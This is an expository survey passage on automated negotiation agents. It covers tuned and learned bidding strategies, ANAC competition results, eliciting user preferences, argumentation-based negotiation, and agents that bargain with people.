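A program can also choose the settings for a strategy designed by hand. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) does this for a flexible BOA agent with 13 settings, including the concession parameter e and the time when the combined acceptance rule takes effect.

The training set paired 20 opponents with 56 scenarios. Negotiations could last a minute each, so trying one combination of settings on all 1,120 pairs could take more than 18 hours. The researchers used a program called SMAC, which needs only some of the pairs. It repeats these steps until its time runs out:

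1. It predicts how well different settings will do, based on earlier results and on features of the scenario and the opponent, such as the number of deals and how far the opponent usually concedes.
2. It tests the most promising settings against the best ones found so far.
3. It drops any that do badly after a few negotiations.

On 16 new opponents and 28 new scenarios, the best automatically tuned agent averaged 0.795, which was 4.2% higher than the 0.763 averaged by the version the researchers had tuned by hand. In a tournament with the same 16 opponents, it scored 5.1% more than the runner-up, SimpleAgent. Without the tuned agent, the top two were only 0.01% apart. The features were important. Of the three agents tuned without them, two did only slightly better than the hand-tuned version and one did slightly worse.

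The main change the program made was to have the agent hold out even longer. In the hand-tuned version, e was 0.05, and the agent had made 82% of its planned shift towards the opponent's interests when 99% of the time had passed. In the best automatic version, e was about 0.001, and the agent had made less than 0.01% of the shift by then. It relied on the acceptance rule, which took effect after 92.5% of the time, to secure a deal. The researchers had removed discounts and reservation values, so these settings suit negotiations in which delay doesn't reduce a deal's value, and the same agent might do badly where it does.

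*Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2022), a later paper by the same team, used SMAC to produce four sets of settings, each chosen to do well where the earlier ones were weak. A selector picks one set for each negotiation, based on the scenario and the opponent's behaviour in earlier encounters. The agent won a tournament by 5.6%. The settings that were best in training averaged 0.815 there but 0.742 in new negotiations, where one of the other sets did better. All four sets scored lower in the new negotiations, so these may have been harder. Choosing the best of the four sets for every negotiation would have given 0.840, which suggests that fitting the strategy to the situation works better than using one good compromise throughout.

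### Learning to choose the deal itself

An agent that learns only a target utility ignores what the deals contain, so it must rely on its opponent model to choose among deals worth about the same to it.

*Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to choose a value for every issue directly. The paper represents the domain as a graph, with a node for each issue and each possible value. The node for "high salary", for example, records how much the agent likes it, whether it was in either side's last offer, and how often each side has proposed it. The network applies the same calculation to every value's node, so it can handle any number of issues and values.

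The agent did well on new, randomly generated problems against the four simple opponents it had trained with. When the researchers added the ANAC 2022 agents to both training and testing, it did much worse, even against the simple opponents. They suggest that the network kept too little of the negotiation's history to tell opponents apart. They also describe many competition agents as playing a game of chicken, in which each side holds out until the last moment. To learn this strategy, an agent has to make a long series of offers that achieve nothing before the one that matters.

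Li and colleagues' agent learns how likely the opponent is to accept each deal, multiplies this probability by the deal's value to the agent, and proposes the deal with the highest result. It also tries some deals whose chance of acceptance is uncertain. If the candidate estimates that the employer is 40% likely to accept a deal worth 0.85 and 80% likely to accept one worth 0.7, the products are 0.34 and 0.56, so it proposes the second deal. The method assumes that an offer does not change the situation for later offers, which is a poor assumption against a tit-for-tat opponent.

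### The 2025 winners

The joint winners of the 2025 main league took very different approaches. One of them, SAC Agent, is named after Soft Actor-Critic, the method Sengupta and colleagues had used. It follows a time-dependent strategy and learns only how fast to concede.

RUFL, short for *Utility Fit Lookahead Agent*, searches a tree of the deals that could follow the current one, down to a fixed depth. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, it gives each branch a probability based on the branch's expected utility v:

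probability is proportional to exp(v / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly RUFL favours the better branches. Suppose a job hunter's best deal could turn out to be worth either 0.7 or 0.85. With T at 0.1, RUFL assigns these results probabilities of 18% and 82%, which gives an expected value of about 0.82. With T at 1, the probabilities are nearly equal. The formula treats results that are good for RUFL as more likely, even though the other side may have strong reason to prevent them.

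Each agent's score was the average of its results in two roles: bargaining with several others in turn, and being one of those others. SAC Agent scored higher than RUFL in the first role (0.733 to 0.714) but lower in the second (0.064 to 0.084). Slides from ANAC show that, among the 12 finalists, SAC Agent had the best result in the first role and the worst in the second.

ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) also gives the qualifying results, in which SAC Agent came first and RUFL third. UFunAtAgent came eleventh in qualifying but third in the final, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of which design is better. Still, SAC Agent's success shows that a partly learned strategy can compete with the best hand-designed ones under new rules. In the supply chain league, agents with hand-written rules won even though the organisers had made it easier that year to train agents by reinforcement learning.

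The 2026 main league ended in August. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 agents for the official competition, with ChangAgent at the top of the last leaderboard. The leaderboard shows only names and scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the leading agents learned their strategies.

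## How can an agent bargain for a user whose preferences it only partly knows?

Almost all the agents described so far, learned or designed by hand, start with a complete utility function for their own side. Real users can seldom supply one. Rating every possible deal in a domain with ten issues of five values each would take more than 18 months without a break, at five seconds per deal. An additive function needs only a weight for each issue and a score for each value, but few job candidates could say whether salary has a weight of 0.7 or 0.6. Saying which of two job offers they prefer is much easier.

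### From a few comparisons to a utility function

Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, estimated a utility function from such comparisons. The unknowns are the points that each value adds to a deal's utility, which are the issue's weight multiplied by the value's score. If the user prefers deal A to deal B, A's points must add up to at least as much as B's, so each comparison gives one inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, then looks for points that fit all the answers:

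minimise the sum of the z's, subject to u(A) − u(B) + z ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0 for each comparison, and u(favourite deal) = 1

Each comparison has its own z, which measures how far the estimate contradicts the user's answer. The user also has to name a favourite deal, because otherwise the program could satisfy every comparison by giving every value zero points.

Many functions can fit the same answers. The inequalities allow ties, so even a function that gives every deal a utility of 1 would satisfy them. The estimate therefore depends partly on which solution the software happens to find.

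Tsimpoukis and colleagues have a simpler version for when the agent knows the scores but not the weights, which must sum to 1. In the job example, let w be the weight of salary and 1 − w the weight of remote days. Suppose the candidate prefers a high salary with no remote days, worth w, to a low salary with four, worth 1 − w. Then w is at least 0.5. If the candidate also prefers the first offer to a middle salary with four remote days, worth 0.5w + (1 − w), then w is at least 2/3.

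These two answers settle the order of all nine deals, so no further comparison among them can narrow the range. A weight of 0.9 gives the same ranking as the true weight of 0.7 but leads to different offers. A linear agent using the true weight starts offering a high salary with no remote days about 32% of the way through the negotiation, while one using 0.9 does so after about 11% because it underestimates what remote days are worth to the candidate.

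A finer choice would help. If the domain also had a fairly high salary with a score of 0.75, the candidate would prefer that salary with four remote days to a high salary with none, so w is at most 0.8. After three answers, w could still be anywhere between 0.67 and 0.8.

If no function fits all the answers, at least one z stays above zero, so the agent can detect that something is wrong. Tsimpoukis and colleagues write that their method can pinpoint the user's mistakes, but it may flag a correct answer instead. Suppose the candidate correctly says they prefer a high salary with no remote days to a middle salary with four, then mistakenly says they prefer a low salary with four remote days to a high salary with none. The total error is smallest when w is 0.5, which fits the mistaken answer and contradicts the correct one.

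Tests of the method used simulated energy trades between neighbours, in domains with 147 and 7,203 possible deals. With about 50 ranked deals, less than 1% of the larger domain, the agent could put nearly all the deals in the right order. The larger domain has 49 times as many deals but less than twice as many unknowns, so the agent needs few extra comparisons.

Another test measured how closely a Conceder agent's demands over 180 rounds followed those of an agent that knew the true utilities. With 50 ranked deals, the average error was less than 0.001 per round. A baseline that gave values points for appearing in highly ranked deals had an average error of about 0.014. The opponent never accepted an offer, so the results don't show how much either error would reduce the user's utility in a final deal. The simulated users also made no mistakes, and their preferences were additive, as the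 method assumes.

Even without any comparisons, an agent that knew all the scores and gave the five issues equal weights made estimates that correlated above 0.7 with the true utilities. As with opponent models, a high correlation can hide an important mistake. In the job example, equal weights give a correlation of 0.93, but the agent would wrongly value a high salary with no remote days the same as a low salary with four remote days.

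### When is another question worth asking?

Unlike an opponent, a user will usually answer questions truthfully, but answering takes time and patience. Researchers model this burden by subtracting a penalty for each question from the utility of the final deal.

In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding (2015) let the agent ask the user exactly what a deal is worth while the negotiation is under way. The agent starts with a rough idea of each deal's utility, perhaps from earlier users, and of the chance that the opponent would accept it. It can propose or accept only deals it has asked about, because any other deal might be worse for the user than no deal.

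The economist Martin Weitzman had solved a problem of the same form in 1979. Pandora has several closed boxes with uncertain prizes. She pays to open each box and can keep only one prize. For each box, she calculates an index z from the cost of opening it, c:

average of max(0, prize − z) = c

She opens the box with the highest index, then the next highest, and stops when the best prize she has found exceeds the index of every unopened box. For the agent, opening a box means asking the user about a deal. The prize is p · u + (1 − p) · a, where p is the chance that the opponent accepts, u is the deal's utility, and a is what the agent expects to get later if the opponent refuses.

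In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent buying software has almost run out of time. Having no software is worth 0.2 to the user, and each question the agent asks lowers the user's utility by 0.2.

| Deal | Possible utility | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's first proposal | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Supplier's second proposal | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
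| A deal nobody has proposed yet | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent asks about the first proposal before the second, although both are worth 0.5 on average, because the first might be excellent and the agent can try something else if it isn't. If the user values the first proposal at more than 0.325, the agent accepts it and asks nothing more. Otherwise, it asks about the untried deal and then proposes it.

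Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. When each question reduced the agent's utility by between 0.1 and 0.7, the rule did better than asking about every deal, asking at random, or choosing the deal with the highest expected value after the deduction. Once the deduction reached about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and walk away with the reservation value of 0.25.

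The rule is optimal only if an answer about one deal gives no information about the others. When preferences are additive, an agent that follows the rule asks unnecessary questions. If the agent knows the scores in the job example and learns that a high salary with no remote days is worth 0.7, it can work out both weights and the utilities of the other eight deals.

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, allowed for links between deals and let the agent propose deals whose utility it does not know exactly. The agent plans a series of offers, starting with the one it expects to be best for the user. To evaluate the plan, it multiplies each offer's expected utility by the chance that the negotiation ends with that offer, and adds up the results. It can then calculate what a question is worth:

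value of a question = average result of the best plan after the answer − result of the best plan now

The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, updates its estimates and repeats the calculation. It stops when no question is worth its cost.

For example, suppose deal A is worth 0.7 to the user, deal B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1, and the opponent has a 50% chance of accepting each. The agent plans to propose B first, then A, with an expected result of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55. It could first ask the user whether B is worth more than 0.75. If so, the plan stays the same and its expected result rises to 0.613. If not, B is worth 0.625 on average, so the agent proposes A first and expects 0.506. These two results average 0.559, about 0.009 more than the agent expects without asking, so the question is worth about 0.009. If A were worth only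 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent would propose B first whatever the answer.

This method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Checking every possible sequence would take far too much computing.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested the method in three small ANAC scenarios with ten rounds. At every cost they tested, it did better than agents that chose questions to split the uncertainty as evenly as possible. Those agents learned more about the user than they needed to, including how the user valued deals the opponent was unlikely to accept. But the method was significantly better than asking nothing only when a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. In the 2015 model, questions were worth asking at much higher costs, partly because the agent could not make an offer without them.

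Other researchers aim to learn as much as possible about the user. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* looks for the series of questions that most reduces uncertainty, and gives optimal algorithms for one type of additive function. In a related approach, *Automated Negotiation Under User Preference Uncertainty*, by Magra, Spreij and colleagues, uses each question to halve the remaining range of possible weights. Learning this much makes sense if the agent will use the answers in many negotiations, where different deals may matter.

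In the 2015 and 2017 experiments, the researchers set the penalty for asking each question and a program gave the answers, so neither study measured how much questions bother real people.

### The 2019 and 2020 competitions

In 2019, ANAC gave each agent a ranking of some of the possible deals. The ranking came from a hidden additive utility function, which the organisers also used to score the agent's agreements. The agents could not ask for more information.

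*Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the leading agents estimated the user's utility function in different ways. AgentGG, which came first with an average utility of 0.757, used frequency statistics. SAGA, which came third with 0.732, used a genetic algorithm to search for a function that ranked outcomes in the same order as the ranking it was given. Bagga and colleagues describe a later agent, ANESIA, that took a similar approach with a different search method. WinkyAgent adjusted its estimate step by step to reduce the error. It came seventh for individual utility but first for the product of both sides' utilities.

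Aydoğan and colleagues concluded that an agent can reconstruct enough of the utility function from a partial ranking to negotiate well. The scores support this, but no agents in the tournament had complete utility functions for comparison, so it is unclear how much the missing information lowered the scores. The agents' bidding strategies also differed, so we can't tell from the results which estimation method was best.

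The next year, agents could ask for more information. Under ANAC's 2020 rules, the initial ranking included the best and worst possible deals, and an agent could ask at any time how another deal compared with those it knew. Each question lowered the agent's score, by default by 0.1, which was as much as the gap between first and thirteenth place in 2019.

There is no published ranking for 2020, but Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023) report in *AhBuNe Agent* that their own agent had the highest individual score. The agent limits the total cost of its questions to 0.05 per negotiation, so it can ask five if each costs 0.01 but none at the default cost.

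If a domain has more than 100 deals and AhBuNe Agent has the user's ranking of fewer than ten, it asks about randomly chosen deals before the negotiation starts, as far as its budget allows. In the last 2% of the time, it can ask again, now about the opponent's own offers. It starts with those that differ most from the opponent's first offer, because they are likely to include the largest concessions. If one of them is good enough for the user, the agent proposes it. These late questions are more likely to be worth their cost because the opponent has already shown that it would agree to the deals.

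AhBuNe Agent starts from the best deal in the user's ranking and changes more of it as time passes, using an estimate of which issues matter most rather than exact utilities. It numbers the ranked deals from worst to best and calculates the average position of each value. In the job example, a full ranking runs from 0 to 8. The average positions are 1, 4 and 7 for a low, middle and high salary, and 3, 4 and 5 for zero, two and four remote days. The standard deviation of these averages is 3 for salary and 1 for remote days, so the agent correctly treats salary as more important. With a short ranking, the method can go wrong if some values appear mostly alongside good or bad values on other issues.

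ANAC soon dropped the challenge. Its 2021 rules returned to the ordinary alternating offers protocol, and NegMAS lists no preference uncertainty in the main league from 2022 to 2025.

### What a ranking of deals leaves out

An agent could know a user's utility function perfectly and still represent the user badly. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues point out in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017) that people also care about how they reach a deal. A job candidate may turn down a good offer because the employer did not seem to listen, or because accepting it would mean losing face. People's preferences can also reverse when the same outcome looks like a loss instead of a gain, and they often judge a deal by what the other side gets.

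Somebody also has to define the issues under negotiation. Most users can't write a formal description of a domain, and an expert's description may be too complicated for them to check. Baarslag and colleagues suggest using two models, an accurate one for the agent's calculations and a simpler one for talking to the user.

A user's preferences may change over months or years, so an agent needs to check them from time to time or it may pursue goals the user no longer has. Long relationships also make new trades possible. A household that needs electricity today but has nothing to offer its neighbour now can promise to supply some next week, which turns a dispute over one resource into a deal that helps both sides. However, neither household knows exactly what it will need next week.

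Users must also trust an agent enough to let it make commitments for them. Baarslag and colleagues argue that the user should understand the possible consequences, but the opponent should not be able to predict the agent's moves. For a minor deal, it may be enough to guarantee that the outcome will fall within a certain range, such as above a lowest acceptable salary. When more is at stake, the agent should also explain the risks. In complex negotiations, it could do most of the bargaining and bring possible deals to the user for comment. Researchers would still have to work out when and how often it should consult the user.

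ANAC has made more progress on long-term bargaining than on the other two problems. Its agents met the same opponents repeatedly in 2022 and negotiated linked deals in 2025, but they did not have to track a user's changing preferences. The human-agent team league planned for 2027 comes closer to the shared control that Baarslag and colleagues proposed.

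## Can agents do better by arguing than by exchanging offers alone?

An offer shows what an agent is willing to accept, but not why. If the employer turns down four remote days, the candidate can't tell whether the office is short of staff or the salary was the real problem, so it has to try other offers. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004), a survey of the field, gives the example of a trade union that rejects a pension plan. The management's agent might respond with different pension plans when the union actually wants shorter working hours. A short explanation from the union would make those offers unnecessary.

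In argumentation-based negotiation, agents can send arguments with their offers or separately. Rahwan and colleagues define an argument as a piece of information that may allow an agent to justify its position or influence the other side's. It can be a criticism of an offer, a reason for a demand, a promise or a threat.

Arguments can also change what the parties are bargaining about. Most of the agents described so far have a fixed set of possible deals and fixed preferences. But a preference may rest on a mistake. A buyer may value one brand of car highly because it wrongly believes the brand is safer, and offers alone won't correct that belief. An argument can also bring in a new issue. For example, a manager who can't afford a pay rise may suggest shorter hours instead.

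An agent that argues needs more parts than a BOA agent. It has to evaluate incoming arguments and update its beliefs, work out which arguments it could make, and choose one to send.

### Threats, rewards and appeals

PERSUADER, an early program of this kind, worked on labour negotiations. *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) used it to model how arguments change negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) then developed a formal logic for such arguments and built a general negotiating agent on it. The agent has beliefs, desires, goals and intentions. Some of its intentions depend on what other agents do, and if another agent refuses to help, it looks for an argument that will change that agent's intentions.

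For example, a robot on Mars asks a second robot to dig for a mineral, and the second robot refuses. The first can threaten to break the other's antenna, or promise to help move its equipment the next day. As Rahwan and colleagues summarise the rule for threats, an agent considers making one if all of these conditions hold:

1. It has asked for an action, and the other agent has refused.
2. The action would defeat one of the other agent's goals.
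3. The threatened act would defeat a goal that the other agent cares about more.
4. The agent believes that the threat is credible and appropriate.

Suppose the second robot refused because digging would delay its own survey. If it cares more about its antenna than about finishing the survey on time, the first robot can use the threat. But the first robot has to know the second robot's priorities to choose this threat.

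The agent has six types of argument, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The examples are for a candidate who wants a high salary.

| Type of argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to prevailing practice | Other employers pay this much for the same job |
| Counterexample | The employer says it never pays this much, but it did last year |
| Appeal to a past promise | The employer promised a high salary at the first interview |
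| Appeal to self-interest | A well-paid employee is less likely to leave |
| Promise of a future reward | The candidate will train new colleagues in return |
| Threat | The candidate will go to work for a competitor |

The agent starts with weak arguments and moves to stronger ones only if it needs to, because promises and threats can have harmful side effects. The survey also covers work by Ramchurn and colleagues, whose agent takes trust into account as well. It uses a strong argument when it badly needs a deal and does not trust the other side, and a weak one when it needs the deal less and trusts the other side more. A threat may work now but reduce the other side's trust, which makes later negotiations harder.

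An agent that receives a threat has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose digging would lower the second robot's utility by 3 units and losing its antenna would lower it by 20. It should dig if it thinks there is more than a 15% chance that the first robot will carry out the threat. The first robot would gain nothing by breaking the antenna once the second had refused, so the second has some reason to doubt the threat. But if the robots meet repeatedly, the first may carry out the threat to protect its reputation.

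Kraus and colleagues demonstrated their agent in a simulated world of blocks, where agents with different plans had to resolve their conflicts. This example illustrates how the arguments work but can't show how often they lead to better deals.

### Revealing the goal behind a demand

In interest-based negotiation, agents explain what they want a resource for, so that they can look for a substitute. This can make new deals possible, whereas a threat only puts pressure on the other side. The approach comes from advice to human negotiators, especially Roger Fisher and William Ury's book *Getting to Yes*.

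*An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) describes a customer who wants to rent a car for four days. Suppose the customer will pay at most $250, and the company won't go below $300. No price suits both, however many offers they exchange. The company then asks what the car is for, and the customer says it is for driving to a conference in Sydney. The company also sells flights to Sydney for $250, which is less than the customer had thought they cost, and they agree on a ticket. The company could earn as much from the ticket as from renting out the car at its full asking price of $400, for example if it makes $100 on either.

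In their model, agents look for substitutes like this:

1. They first bargain in the usual way. Each agent makes an offer whose value to itself is halfway between its own last offer and the other side's, and it stops conceding when it reaches its limit.
2. If they fail to agree, an agent asks why the other wants the resources, and the other reveals the goal behind the request.
3. The first agent works out every plan that would achieve this goal. If it thinks that one of them would be cheaper than the other agent's current plan, it suggests it. If there are several, it suggests the one that would be most profitable for itself.
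4. If it finds no cheaper plan, it can ask about the larger goal behind the first one and try again.
5. An agent that receives a suggestion changes its cost estimates so that the new plan looks slightly cheaper than the old one. The two agents then bargain again.

The agents bargain first because revealing a goal too early can put an agent at a disadvantage. If the company makes more money on flights and learns at the start that the goal is to get to Sydney, it may raise the rental price or pretend that it has no cars.

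Pasquier and colleagues compared agents that used this method with agents that could only bargain. Each agent with a goal had four possible plans, and owners valued their resources at between 50 and 500. The agents misjudged the value of each other's resources by a fixed percentage, which the researchers varied from −70% to +70%. They tested every combination of errors on 100 random problems, with and without the exchange of goals, or 168,200 negotiations in each of three settings. The table shows how many more goals the agents achieved with this method than by bargaining alone, averaged over all the errors.

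| Setting | Whose goals | Extra goals achieved per 100 negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with a goal, and a seller who can suggest plans | Buyer | 2.2 |
| Two agents with goals, only one of which can suggest plans | Agent receiving suggestions | 4.2 |
| Two agents with goals, only one of which can suggest plans | Agent making suggestions | 0.2 |
| Two agents with goals, both of which can suggest plans | Both agents together | 8.1 |

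These averages include many negotiations in which the agents didn't need to discuss their goals. When both agents overvalued the other's resources, they agreed in the first round of bargaining, so the two methods gave identical results. Discussing goals helped when at least one agent undervalued the other's resources and offered too little for them.

Even when bargaining alone would have worked, discussing goals reduced the cost of the agents' plans. When both agents could make suggestions, their combined saving averaged 67.6. This figure is less reliable than the number of extra goals, because the researchers seem to have measured costs by the agents' own estimates, which change when they accept a suggestion. In one worked example, an agent would have spent 1,200 without advice. It switches to a plan that it first estimated at 1,209, but the other agent's advice lowers that estimate to 1,191,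 and the researchers count this as an improvement.

Giving advice sometimes hurt the adviser. When only one agent could make suggestions, it achieved 1.8 fewer goals per 100 negotiations if it overestimated the other's resources while the other underestimated its own. An agent that receives a suggestion reconsiders all its plans, including those that have already failed. The adviser abandons each plan after one failure, so it can run out of plans before the other agent does. The researchers' rules for abandoning plans cause this problem, and different rules might avoid it.

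Agents that discussed their goals also sent more messages, but planning was a bigger obstacle to using the method on large problems. The number of plans to check grows exponentially with the number of ways to achieve each goal. Agents that only bargain also have to search their own plans.

### Arguing about obligations

Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *Dialogue games that agents play within a society*, studied arguments in a larger group. Each of their 30 agents had 20 to 30 tasks, worth £1,000 on average, and could pay others to do them. The agents had roles, such as student or supervisor, that obliged them to do certain kinds of work for each other or pay a penalty for refusing.

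These obligations make more deals possible. Suppose a selling agent normally charges £1,000 for a task but owes the buyer a £400 penalty if it refuses. It should accept anything above £600. A buyer who values the task at £800 can therefore make a deal with the seller, but only if the seller knows about its obligation.

The researchers hid some of the roles from the agents to create disagreements about who owed what. In one version of the simulation, an agent whose request was refused claimed the penalty and took whatever the other agent thought it owed. In the other, an agent that received less than it expected could argue. Both sides then gave their reasons, such as the roles they believed they had, and corrected any mistakes.

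With three roles, agents started out knowing 60% of the information about roles. Those that argued knew about 90% of it by the end, while those that didn't argue still knew only 60%. The group's total earnings fell when agents started with less information, but they fell more slowly when agents could argue.

Arguing also reduced the number of messages. With half the information missing, agents that could argue sent 294,322 negotiation messages on average, about 12% fewer than the 335,424 sent by those that couldn't. The arguments themselves added only about 0.2%. Pasquier and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their two agents had only one problem to solve, while an agent in the larger group could use what it learned in many later negotiations.

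Arguing made no difference when the agents knew all the roles, because they had nothing to correct, or when they knew none, because no agent noticed that a penalty was missing. It also helped less with up to 20 roles than with three, because an agent that had overlooked one obligation could usually appeal to another. With that many roles, arguing was clearly useful only when 80% to 90% of the information was missing.

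Agents sent the fewest messages when they asked for a reason after the first refusal instead of waiting until all their offers had failed. They stopped asking for similar work if they learned that the other agent lacked the skill for a task, and if they learned that their price was too low, they could go straight to one it would accept.

In another test, agents kept quiet about a role if they would lose more from its obligations than they would gain from its rights. The group then earned slightly less and sent more messages. All the agents followed this policy, so the test doesn't show whether a single agent could gain by hiding its role while the others were open.

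Karunatillake and colleagues got a larger improvement by letting agents trade their rights. An agent could give up a claim it didn't need in return for a stronger claim to the help it wanted. The share of tasks that agents completed rose from 61.5% to 69.4% when they traded claims for the current period, and to 71.9% when they could also trade future claims. The number of messages fell by 10% and 14%, respectively. These gains came from having more to bargain over, so they are not evidence that giving reasons works better than making offers.

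In both studies, arguing helped mainly because agents could fill gaps and correct mistakes in each other's information. The customer who wants to rent a car, for example, could make any number of offers without learning the price of a flight. In the ANAC scenarios, by contrast, agents know all the possible deals and can often find a good one by making thousands of offers.

### Why competitions have stayed with offers

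ANAC's main league has usually used the alternating offers protocol, which does not let agents give reasons for their offers. The organisers also set the utility functions in advance, so an argument would not change what any deal was worth to an agent's own side, though the agent could learn something about its opponent from it.

To add arguments, the organisers would need a language that every team's agent could understand. FIPA ACL, a widely known standard for communication between agents, has 22 message types, but Rahwan and colleagues point out that none is specifically for criticising an offer or asking for the reason behind a claim. Even a simple conditional can be ambiguous. "If you dig, I will move your equipment" is a promise if the other robot wants its equipment moved, but a threat if it doesn't. Agents also need shared knowledge about the subject. Pasquier and colleagues gave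 both agents a complete list of the possible goals and the ways to achieve them, and a competition would need such a list for every new scenario.

Agents that write in English don't need a special language for their reasons, but they still have to decide what to believe. Both experiments avoided this problem. Karunatillake and colleagues assumed that agents never tried to deceive each other, and agents could use the simulation to check whether a disputed claim was true. Arguing still worked better than not arguing when the researchers made this check fail to settle 60% or even 80% of disputes, but the agents remained honest. Pasquier and colleagues had agents believe every suggestion they received. They acknowledge that an agent could hide a goal, invent one or give false information. They found no case where an agent could easily see that it would gain by breaking the rules, but they could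 not prove that following the rules was always best.

In a competition, designers would have a strong incentive to look for lies that help their agents, including false statements about what the agents want. Some claims are easy to check because the speaker has to act on them. If the rental company says it can provide a flight for $250, the customer can ask to buy the ticket at that price. A candidate's claim to have another job offer is harder to test, because the employer can't see the offer and may lose the candidate if it treats the claim as a bluff.

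## How do agents fare when they bargain with people?

People routinely use arguments, promises and threats when they bargain. They also get annoyed, return favours and reject deals that seem unfair, so an agent that does well against other programs can do badly against a person.

### Why people are different opponents

People make far fewer offers than programs do. An opponent model may need hundreds of offers to make good predictions, but a person and an agent seldom exchange more than 20 or 30, according to *Conflict-based negotiation strategy for human-agent negotiation* (2023). Some bidding strategies, such as MiCRO, also need many offers. In the tobacco negotiation, if a person made ten different offers, MiCRO would propose at most the 11 deals, out of 576, that score highest for its own side.

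People also care about fairness. In the job example, a high salary with two remote days is worth 0.35 to the employer, above its reservation value of 0.3, so a program would accept the deal if it expected no better offer. But the same deal is worth 0.85 to the candidate. Suppose a human employer dislikes coming off worse and subtracts a fifth of the gap between the two utilities. The deal is then worth 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is below the reservation value, so the employer refuses it. In practice the employer can't see the candidate's utility, so the decision depends on how fair the deal looks.

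In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. People often reject small shares, even though accepting any amount above zero would leave them with more money. *Automated Negotiations* (Lin and Kraus, 2010), a survey of agents that had bargained with people, cites an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues in which people rejected unfair offers significantly more often from a person than from a computer. An agent may therefore be able to drive a harder bargain than a human negotiator could, if people know it is a program.

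In one study from the survey, Jonker and colleagues built an agent that guesses the opponent's preferences from its offers. Agent buyers facing agent sellers usually did better than human buyers facing human sellers. Human buyers facing agent sellers did somewhat better still, which the researchers attributed to people making the agent concede more than they conceded themselves.

Lin and Kraus conclude that researchers can't judge such agents without testing them on people, which is slow and expensive. As a partial substitute, Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, propose testing an agent against programs that other people have written, and they found that this makes evaluation easier. It is a sensible way to weed out weak designs, but programs don't get angry as people do, and their authors had time to think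 about every move.

### From equilibrium play to learning from people

Diplomat, which Kraus and Lehmann built in the 1980s, played the board game Diplomacy against people. Players negotiate alliances and are free to break their promises. Diplomat's designers could change its personality traits from one game to the next. The program estimated its rivals' traits, such as their attitude to risk, to judge whether they would keep their word, and it decided partly at random whether to keep its own promises. Diplomat played well, and most of the people could not tell which player was the program. But the games took so long that the researchers could not run enough for statistically significant results.

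A later agent used game theory. Kraus and colleagues modelled a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain and calculated an equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every stage. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reports that people who negotiated with an agent that played its side of the equilibrium became frustrated, and that the talks often ended without a deal. The equilibrium agreement did not change over time, so the agent never compromised.

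The researchers kept the equilibrium as a starting point and added rules of thumb to create an agent called EQH:

1. It opens with a demand above the equilibrium deal, to leave room for concessions.
2. It accepts offers worth slightly less than the equilibrium deal, up to a margin that its owner sets.
3. It watches for threats and other signs that the person is about to walk out, and walks out first if that would be better for it.

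EQH got higher scores than people in both roles, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. When EQH negotiated with a person, the two sides' total utility was significantly higher than when two people negotiated. EQH proposed only Pareto-efficient deals, while pairs of people settled for less efficient ones.

In the fishing dispute, both sides knew each other's preferences. The next design, QOAgent by Lin and colleagues, had to infer its opponent's preferences by matching the opponent to a profile on a short list. It chooses offers using a maximin rule, which favours the deal that gives the worse-off side the most. In the job example, that deal is a high salary with no remote days, because no other deal gives both sides at least 0.7.

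Lin and colleagues tested QOAgent on people in the tobacco negotiation between England and Zimbabwe and in a job negotiation. It reached more agreements and scored higher than people did, and total utility was higher when it took part. Its advantage in individual scores was again significant for only one role in each negotiation, England and the job candidate. In the records of the talks, people seemed to pay more attention to what an offer contained than to how many points it was worth to them, which may partly explain the agent's success. This was especially so in the job negotiation, where they could easily imagine themselves in the role.

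KBAgent, by Oshrat and colleagues, uses a database of other people's negotiations instead of a list of profiles, and a fairly small number of negotiations was enough. It scored higher than QOAgent and significantly higher than people in both roles. Opponent models added little when programs exchanged thousands of offers, but they appear to be more useful with people, who make few offers and share habits.

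All these agents used menus or a restricted language. When the researchers gave KBAgent a module that translated typed English into its formal language, its scores were fairly low. This was because people in a chat tend to settle one issue at a time and agree on parts of a deal, whereas KBAgent proposed complete deals. Settling issues separately makes it harder to trade one for another, but an agent that insists on complete deals may get no answer it can use.

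NegoChat, a revised version, opens with a complete offer to anchor the rest of the talks. If the person refuses, it goes through the issues one by one, in order of how urgent people usually find them. In the job negotiation, NegoChat scored significantly higher than KBAgent did with the same language module, and finished sooner. However, people did worse on average against NegoChat than against KBAgent, so part of NegoChat's gain came at their expense. The combined score of both sides was not significantly higher.

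### When does game theory work on people?

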